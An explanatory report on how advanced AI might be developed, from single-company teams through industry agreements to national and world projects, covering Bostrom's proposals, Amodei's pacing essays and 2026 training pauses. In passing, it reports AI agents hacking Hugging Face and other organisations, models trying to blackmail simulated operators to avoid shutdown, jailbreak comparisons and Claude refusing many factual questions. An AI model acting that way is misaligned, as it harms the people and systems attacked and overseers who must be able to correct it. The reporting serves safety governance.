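# Scales of Collaboration on Advanced AI: From a Single Research Team to an International Project

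## The scales of collaboration and how to compare them

Advanced artificial intelligence could come from one company's research team, from a single project run by the whole world, or from several arrangements in between. Choosing among them is a problem in AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that might steer the technology. People who work on it mostly have two possible inventions in mind: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people do, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) sketch how AGI might lead to superintelligence. In their scenario, machines that can cheaply replace almost all human labour can also do research, so early versions may quickly build better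 ones. Economic growth might then rise by several orders of magnitude. They assume this scenario without claiming to have shown that it will happen.

Two resources, compute and model weights, largely determine who can take part. Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

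At the end of 2026 the frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest current capability, are private companies, and none of the tallies cited here includes a government as a developer. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and Alibaba of China launched its Qwen4-Max in the same period. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models released by the three American companies and Meta in the year to that point, 12 of them in the last six weeks. The lead, meaning how far the front-runner is ahead of the next developer in time or capability, is small. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* put Claude Fable 5.2 first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points.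 After OpenAI responded with GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reported that Fable was still ahead at its maximum setting, but that the leading models tied at 62 when Fable ran at a more reasonable setting.

### Five scales

The smallest scale is a team within one company, such as the Anthropic team that produced Claude Fable 5.2. The company provides the compute, holds the model's weights and decides when to release it.

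Companies can also stay separate and bind themselves by agreement. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the body is modeled on the American self-regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reported that the three companies plan to proceed without government oversight and hope to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

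The nearest existing example of a national project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. American officials compare its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), the Department of Energy chose 278 research projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026, and the White House put the federal commitment at over $5 billion. The mission aims to speed up science with AI in fields such as fusion and new materials, not to train a bigger chatbot, so it resembles an AGI project more in its form and public funding than in its goal.

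Several states could build AI together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led project among allies, run as a public-private partnership in which governments fund and oversee the work and companies carry it out. Part of the reasoning is that if a single training run costs tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, only large companies and states could afford it, which rules out start-ups, universities and open-source groups.

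The largest scale is a single project for the whole world. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers such a project as a way to exit a treaty that has halted or limited AI development. The signatories would replace the competing companies with the unified project, set its balance between development and safety research, and keep the power to restrict it.

| Scale | Example | Status in December 2026 |
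|---|---|---|
| A team within one company | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | Released in November |
| Agreements between companies | Standards body of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned |
| A national project | US Genesis Mission | Running, for science rather than AGI |
| A project of several states | US-led allied public-private partnership | Proposal |
| One project for the world | Unified project under a treaty | Proposal |

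*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) uses "collaboration" only for parties who jointly pursue shared goals. A testing exercise that the American and British AI safety institutes run together meets this definition, but a statement in which governments reaffirm their good intentions does not. The accord that six American companies have signed with the White House is a borderline case, because the companies share deadlines but each takes the agreed steps separately. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed, among other things, to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027.

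### What the partners pool and what they forbid

The scale of a collaboration describes who the partners are, but not what they share, which can differ completely between two arrangements of the same size. In a joint project in the full sense, several organisations or states share the resources and decisions of a single development effort, but many arrangements involve much less sharing.

Safety findings are usually the easiest thing to pool, because a rival who learns how to test a model for dangerous behaviour does not get the model itself. Even bitter opponents have done something similar. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union developed and tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a 1974 treaty on nuclear tests. The two countries continued to compete in nuclear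 weapons while sharing this technique. The parallel is limited because some research on controlling AI also makes AI more capable, which may give a company commercial reasons to withhold it.

A partner that leaves a project can withdraw its data centres, but nobody can recover model weights that another partner has already copied. An embedded evaluator, an outside safety tester with nearly the same access to a company's systems as an employee, sees much of the company's work but has no vote in its decisions. At the other extreme, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), imagines a project that is sponsored by all of humanity, represented by the United Nations General Assembly, and employs a single scientist. He uses "breadth" to mean the number of people with a say in a collaboration's aims. Sponsors may also merge their research without giving the project a mandate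 to govern the world with the result.

Partners can pool profits by buying stakes in one another, which gives each a reason to want the others to succeed. Benefit sharing goes further by giving people or states outside the project part of its income, services or ownership.

Joint projects also differ in whether they are exclusive, meaning that their members forbid comparable development elsewhere. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that even a national project would probably have to prevent unauthorised development, by absorbing friendly projects and blocking adversaries. It leaves open whether the government would then run one enormous project or several under one roof. The treaty proposal in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* likewise assumes that everyone outside the world project stays under the original restrictions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial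 Intelligence* (2024) describes one version of a "CERN for AI", an idea named after the European particle physics laboratory, that would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research. Such a laboratory could have a hundred member states and still leave every company free to carry on, so it would change far less than a single country's project that absorbed its domestic industry and obstructed foreign projects.

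### Bostrom's case for collaboration

Chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains an early and unusually complete argument for collaboration. It starts from the race dynamic, in which each competitor is under pressure to spend less on safety to avoid being overtaken. Fear alone can produce this pressure. Bostrom writes that the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly had they not wrongly believed that Germany might be close to one. A close race makes matters worse, and in the simple formal model he uses, so does each additional team. In a race between states, a country that is falling behind might also attack its rival, or the front-runner, expecting this, might attack first. But Bostrom expects most of the harm to come from neglected precautions, so he considers a race between companies almost as bad as one between states.

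*Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, lists five benefits of collaboration, four of which follow from removing this pressure. Developers who do not fear a rival can do more safety work. They can also go more slowly, which leaves time for considered responses. The motives for conflict weaken, and researchers who no longer compete are more willing to share what they know about controlling the systems.

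The claim about speed is the weakest of the four. Bostrom concedes that collaboration might also advance the technology, which could make it counterproductive for safety. He also no longer treats delay as a clear benefit. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes his recent working paper on the timing of superintelligence as a mathematical case for cautious acceleration and a marked change from the precautionary stance of the book.

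The fifth benefit is a fairer outcome. Sponsors want at least their own share, so more sponsors means more people with a share. A larger membership also has more personal ties to outsiders, a better chance of including someone who wants to benefit everyone, and probably more public oversight. Its members also give up a smaller fraction of their gains if they share equally with outsiders. Suppose nine tenths of humanity already belong to the project and hold its gains equally. Bringing the remaining tenth up to the same level would take at most 10 per cent of what the members have. If the project covered only one tenth of humanity, it would take up to 90 per cent.

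Bostrom adds a moral reason and a selfish one for spreading the gains widely. Whoever builds superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who never consented, so fairness seems to require that everyone also get some of the benefits. The selfish reason is that wealth has diminishing returns, so if the total is astronomically large, most people would prefer a guaranteed small share to a tiny chance of getting it all. He notes two exceptions. People who care about rank can never all be satisfied, and future technology might let people buy extra years of life or mental capacity, so that a second fortune would be worth nearly as much as the first.

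Before anyone knows who will develop superintelligence first, a promise to share its benefits works like insurance, so every party has some reason to sign. Near the end, the front-runner can see what it would be giving away. But a formal worldwide agreement is hard to reach while few governments take the prospect of superintelligence seriously. Bostrom therefore proposed starting with a norm, which requires no treaty and does not hasten the technology. His common good principle holds that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so solely to benefit humanity as a whole, and should follow ethical ideals that most people can accept. Companies could adopt it voluntarily, for example by promising to give away profits above some very high ceiling, and states could later make it law.

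Some of the early uncertainty about who will finish first has gone, but more for some parties than for others. The best American models are nearly level, so none of the three companies that make them can be confident of finishing first, and an agreement among them can still insure each one against losing. A country with no frontier developer has much less doubt about its position, and it has less to offer in exchange for a share.

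The reading group also printed objections from the policy researcher Miles Brundage. He argued that a secretive international effort makes sense mainly if the last steps to superintelligence are easy and sudden, and that the case weakens if progress is slow and difficult. He also doubted that safety and capability trade off as neatly as the racing model assumes, because customers may reward companies whose products behave well. The many releases in 2026 look more like the gradual progress he described than a single leap, although a leap could still come later. The evidence on customers is mixed. thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra brilliant at hard problems, poor at working out what the user wanted and apparently "pretty misaligned", and described most feedback as negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to make future models nicer to work with. Users do object, at least to faults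 they can notice, but in this case they did so after the release.

One participant objected that small teams who know each other well write the best software, and that an international project would probably run late, overspend and deliver something full of bugs. He proposed instead a core team in one place, with outside teams who study its work and look for flaws. The outside teams' job would be close to that of an embedded evaluator, and the proposal shows that a collaboration can bring in more people to check the work without enlarging the team that does it.

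### Three tests

Researchers in AI governance do not agree on which kind of project would do best, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* acknowledges. This is partly because an arrangement can be good for one purpose and poor for another. Each arrangement can therefore be judged separately on safety, fair distribution of the benefits, and political feasibility.

Safety is the chance of developing advanced AI without a catastrophe. That chance can't be measured directly from a project's design, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest a proxy, which is how much effort, adjusted for quality, would go into AI safety under a given policy. They also write that developers in a race invest less in safety research, resist delays for installing and testing control methods, and have less room for methods that use a lot of computation. The risk of war also counts, since a project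 of allies might end the race among its members but frighten an outside state into treating it as a security threat.

Fair distribution concerns who receives the income, services and ownership, and who has a say. A private company that makes decisions for all of humanity has a legitimacy problem however well it behaves, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that an international project would have less of one, especially if its members are democratically accountable and come from every region. The timing of the benefits also matters. Bostrom and colleagues count it as a separate good that people alive today should live to enjoy some of them, so a very slow project does worse on this count even if it eventually shares everything equally.

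Political feasibility depends on who must consent and what each of them gives up. The planned standards body needs the consent of three companies that are already working on it. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a world project would need a perhaps unprecedented level of coordination between states and, if it succeeded, could become powerful relative to any single signatory. A government with a strong AI industry would have to give up a possible lead to a body that might become more powerful than it is.

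## Development by separate companies

Private companies already build the most advanced AI, so leaving development to them requires no new agreement. This arrangement also has advantages, starting with the strengths of a small team.

### What a small team does well, and what it can't afford

A team of five people in one room can change course in an afternoon, while a consortium has to consult its members first. Working side by side also gives the team tacit knowledge, such as a feel for when a training run is going wrong, that is hard to write down.

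Growth makes coordination harder, partly because the number of communication channels rises faster than the number of staff. If everyone in a group of n people has to keep in touch with everyone else, the group has n(n-1)/2 channels, which is 10 for 5 people and 1,225 for 50. Large organisations avoid most of this by splitting into teams. Ten teams of five whose leaders talk to each other need only 100 channels inside the teams and 45 between the leaders. But a finding then has to pass through two leaders to reach another team, which works badly for knowledge that nobody has written down.

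A small team can also keep secrets more easily. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access to the model weights has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. A team of 5 then has about a 5 per cent chance of a leak that year, and a team of 50 has almost a 40 per cent chance. But outsiders can't easily check the work of a team that keeps its secrets well.

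The cost of compute prevents any small team from staying at the frontier alone. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 its operating expenses were $12.65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The company spent $7.33 billion of that on computing and cloud capacity, three times as much as the year before, and had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

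Anthropic has since signed much larger contracts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists at least $110 billion for Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, another AI company, on terms that run into 2029. Once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic's annual revenue at the pace of early 2026, when it took in $16.3 billion in six months. The company has committed at least $417 billion to chips and servers since late 2025, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Including cancellable and planned contracts nearly doubles that sum. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

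Companies that need this much compute form financial and commercial ties with the firms that supply it. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply it with compute and resell its models, although Google also trains competing models. In 2023 Google merged two of its own research groups, Google Brain and the London-based DeepMind, to form Google DeepMind. In practice, the separate companies developing AI are a few large ones that own parts of each other and buy from each other.

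### The case for having several companies

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes the usual argument for competition, that it drives progress, gives people a choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A single project would leave customers and governments with no alternative if its managers behaved badly.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), adds an argument about safety in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. His main example is hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A merged project would lose this mechanism,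 because there would be no competitor to copy and no other employer for a dissatisfied researcher to choose.

Amodei concedes that a leading company has more of this influence but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that by racing toward superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic also encourages others to race. He considers the example "woefully inadequate" and points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can set one too. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. The evidence for the hiring effect is Amodei's own recollection, so its size is uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that researchers can see and care about. It gives companies less reason to copy a precaution that is expensive and that outsiders can't see.

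### Bostrom's open global investment model

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the case for collaboration, proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that one or more companies develop AGI while people all over the world own their shares and governments set the rules. He considers the existing industry a rough approximation of this, so supporting the model means making some improvements and, perhaps more importantly, resisting changes such as nationalisation that would lead away from it.

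In the fullest version, a single "AGI Corp" sells its shares on a stock exchange. Individuals, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) from any country can buy them. Foreign governments can too, including strategic rivals of the host country, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. A rival state that owns part of the company profits if the company succeeds, so it has less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. Ideally, charities with a mission to benefit all of humanity would also hold a significant portion of the shares.

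Investors will only believe in those profits if they trust the host government not to take them. Bostrom expects a successful AGI company to be a tempting target, more so than the defence contractors that now supply the American government. It might earn enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame it for the loss of their jobs. He therefore proposes several kinds of protection against expropriation:

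- The government promises not to nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell their shares, ideally in laws and treaties.
- The company keeps some data centres and intellectual property abroad, so a government that seized the rest would not get everything.
- Foreign countries hold cryptographic keys that the company's data centres need in order to keep running.

Suppose nine countries each hold one of the keys, and the data centres run only as long as they regularly receive signed messages from at least four of them. No single country could halt the project, but six, a two-thirds majority, could do so by withholding their messages until the host respects the shareholders' rights. It is hard to imagine an American government accepting this for a technology it considers vital to national security. Bostrom relies more on the shareholders themselves, since influential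 people who own part of the company have a personal reason to oppose its seizure.

To strengthen corporate governance, the board would meet more often than usual and have its own resources for internal oversight. The company could also register as a public benefit corporation, an American legal form that gives directors more freedom to put a public mission ahead of profit. Shareholding governments could then sue if the company neglected that mission. Bostrom also separates votes from profits. In his example, all shares earn the same profit, but a Class A share has 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but the other two classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, as a reward for accepting it.

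The host government would write most of those rules. It could block an unsafe product, stop development until the company met safety and security standards, and vet technical staff to prevent espionage. Ordinary regulation may be too slow if AI advances very quickly, so Bostrom suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials who work inside the company or, at the extreme, a public-private partnership. Each step would bring the government closer to the control that investors fear, and he accepts that investors would need additional guarantees.

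The model also includes whatever international agreements states can reach, which might include common safety standards, arms control or non-aggression pacts. The company could start under ordinary company law, and states could add a treaty later.

Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several should develop advanced AI. To favour a single company, the government could subsidise it, obstruct its competitors and waive antitrust law so that it could buy them. That might give the company a large enough lead to slow down at a dangerous moment. Having several companies would be closer to the present situation and would leave each with less power.

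### Why he prefers it to a state project

Bostrom compares his model with CERN, the Manhattan Project and Intelsat. The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Intelsat was a consortium of governments, based in Washington, that built a global network of communications satellites.

| Model for AGI | Owners | Source of money | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
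| Open global investment | Anyone who buys shares | Private investors and existing state funds | A share sale under existing law |
| Manhattan Project | One government | That government | A national programme |
| CERN | Member states | Member governments | A new international organisation |
| Intelsat | Member states, with votes according to investment and use | Member governments | A treaty |

An American Manhattan Project for AGI would exclude the 95.8 per cent of the world's population who live elsewhere, and Bostrom doubts that even Americans would control it. Only a few congressional leaders knew that the original Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Truman learned of it after President Roosevelt's death. Under open global investment, the company and the government could each obstruct the other, which would make it harder for either to seize extreme power. Current executives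 and investors would also resist open global investment less than nationalisation.

His main objection to a CERN for AGI is security. Physicists at CERN have no dangerous secrets to protect, but an AGI laboratory with staff from many countries would have to prevent the theft of code and weights for models that no one had yet made safe. He also doubts that such a laboratory could move as fast as a company. It would be more equitable than a Manhattan Project and perhaps more acceptable to the great powers, but it would need a separate ban to eliminate competing projects.

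Intelsat comes closest to Bostrom's model, because its members invested for a return and had influence roughly in proportion to their contributions. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries still set up a competing system, Intersputnik. Unlike Intelsat, Bostrom's model would allow private owners. He expects rich and powerful shareholders to protect AGI Corp, just as prominent local families sometimes protect multinational companies that take them on as co-investors in countries with unreliable courts. He concedes that a consortium of governments might seem more legitimate than a foreign company. Other states might also get better tax terms from a consortium, since by default the tax on a company's profits goes mainly to its home country.

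Much of this argument depends on AGI being near. Governments may need years or decades to negotiate a treaty, build an institution and recruit its staff, whereas companies, stock exchanges and property law already exist. If AGI were thirty years away, speed would matter much less, and the greater fairness of an international project would matter more. Bostrom also admits that China might give up its own projects for an intergovernmental one but not for an American company. He thinks both prospects are remote at present, and that a change large enough to make the first possible might also make the second possible.

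Since he wrote the paper in June 2025, the industry has moved toward wider shareholding. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027. Neither listing prevents a government from intervening in the company.

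### Objections to open global investment

People can own shares in a company without having any control over it. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special Class F share. Together with the employees, they can also overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would take over once enough founders had left. Something similar could happen under Bostrom's illustrative numbers. If the public held a million Class A shares and the founders held a thousand Class C shares, each side would have a million votes, although the founders would receive only a thousandth of the profits.

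Bostrom replies that votes should ideally be as widespread as profits, and that founders may need extra votes to protect a mission from impatient investors. These aims conflict. The more votes the founders keep, the less a foreign government gains by investing instead of building its own AI. He also notes that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500, and compares this to voters delegating power to politicians. The comparison is weak on one point, because investors, unlike voters, can buy more votes.

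Another objection is that people who expect a fortune from building AGI have a reason to play down a danger that everyone else shares. One remedy would be to require the project's leaders to permanently give up any chance of owning more than a few million dollars. But a leader without independent wealth might be easier for richer people to pressure. Bostrom suggests that AGI would affect shareholders' lives so deeply that they would consider more than their dividends. This argument seems more persuasive for a single company than for several, since he concedes that if one company declines to sell a harmful product, a competitor may sell it instead.

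People who own no shares would have the least influence, and most of them live in poor countries. Bostrom calls this unfortunate but asks what the realistic alternative would give them. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf, and taxes on the company's profits would pay for public services. He puts inequality at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for an American state project, on a standard scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one person owns everything. These estimates support his claim that shareholding is less unequal than nationalisation by one country, but they don't show that shareholding is fair. He agrees that a project run by the United Nations would include more people if anyone could set it up.

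He also acknowledges that the host government may forbid the company to sell its best models abroad, and that money from shares does not protect a country against an army with better AI. China might therefore continue its own projects even if it owned a large stake and trusted the United States to respect its ownership. He claims only that investment might make such projects somewhat smaller or less urgent.

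### What companies have done on their own

If several companies develop AGI, each has to decide for itself when to slow down, and competition discourages it from doing so. In 2026 two companies tried to slow down. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that several companies had recently lost control of their models during tests. OpenAI announced in July that its AI had broken into the start-up Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.

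On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", it said. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI had released the next version, GPT-6.2, by mid-November, so the most visible effects were one cancelled model and some weeks of delay. The company made these decisions itself, and the public knows the length and scope of the pauses mainly from its statements.

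Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after dozens had already switched. It has also set up restricted computing clusters that make its model weights harder to steal, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

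Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over another American company, or between 12 and 23 per cent of a lead of six to twelve months over a Chinese one. It would also cost money. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and the company told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive. Anthropic would also have to keep paying for compute during the delay. Six weeks of the SpaceXAI capacity alone will cost about $4.3 billion at the full rate, although Anthropic can still use those chips to serve customers.

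Investors did not seem to mind the delay. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was a response to the delay. The blog also notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on schedule, ten days before its listing. An earlier decision may have been more damaging. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead.

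Tech Trenches mainly complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when the safety work is good enough, just as it decided to withdraw an earlier pledge to pause. Its prospectus of 26 October gives some independent reason to believe the delay is real, because it already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" and, as the blog concedes, a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus is not evidence of the delay's exact length or of what the company achieved with it.

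Embedded evaluators could check both, and Anthropic has begun working with them. The non-profit METR has also examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, at the company's invitation. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests that a good outside team can learn things a company might prefer to play down. But thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. On 30 November, both companies published proposals for common rules.

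## Agreements between companies

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. If it is eight weeks ahead of its nearest rival and delays a model by six weeks, its lead falls to two. If both companies delay by six weeks, the lead stays at eight, so they may agree to a limit that neither would accept alone.

Rival companies can cooperate to different degrees. Sharing safety findings is a small concession, and letting competitors test their models is a somewhat larger one, because it reveals the models' faults. Common standards restrict how companies build and release models, common limits on pace restrict how fast they improve them, and a merger ends the competition between them.

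### Sharing findings and testing each other's models

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum funds research and publishes advice on how to test models for dangerous abilities. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and new capabilities that could cause serious harm. If one company discovers a trick that makes its model help with a cyberattack, the others can check whether it works on theirs, but the agreement doesn't oblige any company to delay a model.

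OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025. They tested each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. Each gave the other access through its API, the interface outside programmers use, so neither had to hand over model weights. Each also relaxed some of the external safeguards that normally screen users' requests. Each company ran its own tests, so the models faced situations their makers had not designed.

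Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, largely in simulated conversations and tasks that gave the models a chance to misbehave. It found that o3, which reasons step by step before it answers, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users who wanted to make drugs or biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their simulated operators to avoid being shut down.

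In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of factual questions, so they rarely gave false answers. OpenAI's models answered more often but were also wrong more often.

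Both companies warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, partly because each knew its own models better than the other's. The tests also came late, covering models that the public could already use, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the companies published the results. Testing unreleased models would have been more useful for safety, but it would have shown each company what its rival was about to sell. The relationship was also fragile. That summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of use, but promised to keep access open for safety tests.

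### A standards body and a White House accord

The companies proposed more ambitious agreements in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The proposals differ most in who could act against a company that ignored them.

| Proposal | What companies would do | Who could act against a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Follow common rules on testing and incident reports | The authority, with powers still undefined |
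| White House accord, 29 September | Adopt internal controls and hire an external auditor | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Admit embedded evaluators and agree on limits to pace | Evaluators could publish a breach but not punish it |
| Amodei's essay, 30 November | Pass audits and wait before using a new model to build the next | A government authority, which could block training or release |
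| OpenAI's memo, 30 November | Prove that safeguards are sufficient before crossing capability thresholds | Not specified |

The idea of a standards body goes back to July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before their release. The Straits Times reported that he expected most of the money to come from industry, because the testers would need excellent staff and a lot of compute. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing the idea before Amodei called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

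Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to reports summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies originally wanted a body under federal oversight, but changed the plan after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

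A voluntary AI authority modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. FINRA is a private body that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so expulsion can end a broker's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. An AI company that left a voluntary authority could go on selling its models. It might lose customers, but only if they insist on certified products.

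The White House accord has a similar weakness. A company that failed to hire an external auditor in time would be breaking a public promise, not a law. President Trump did say he would name someone to oversee the accord, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord's main advantage is that it includes Meta and SpaceX, which are not founders of the planned authority.

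### Amodei's proposals for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up the development of better AI (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Under his proposal, companies would continue training but take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

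Amodei also explains how the extra time would be used. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later models. Researchers can learn about those dangers from current models, and Amodei believes another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

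Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes Amodei's offer to the evaluators, which includes a desk in Anthropic's offices, an entry badge, a company computer and direct access to staff. The evaluators could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely made it look bad.

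Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and thezvi praises both commitments despite the limits that the companies have since put on access.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the officials whom regulators station inside banks. Karpf, who studies technology and politics, replies in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator from METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't fine it. Evaluators still have some value, because competitors are more likely to keep a promise if they can see that others are keeping theirs.

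Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, relies much more on the state. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles that he wants Congress to adopt for companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies assess the risks when they start to train a frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
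- A government agency, or testers whom the government has licensed, examine the models. If the risk is unacceptable, the authorities can block a release, and can also block training or use inside the company.
- Every company admits embedded evaluators.
- A company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
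- The authorities can stop training or deployment if a model's safety and security don't match its level of capability.

The waiting period is the most original of these. Suppose a company produces a new model every 120 days. With a 90-day wait, it could use each model for only the last 30 days of work on its successor. If AI help then cut the interval between models to 60 days, even a 60-day wait would keep each model out of the work on its immediate successor. Human researchers could study the new model during the wait. The company could still use its older models, so the wait would slow recursive self-improvement but not stop it. A company might also try to avoid the rule by making many improvements, each too small to count as a large jump in capability.

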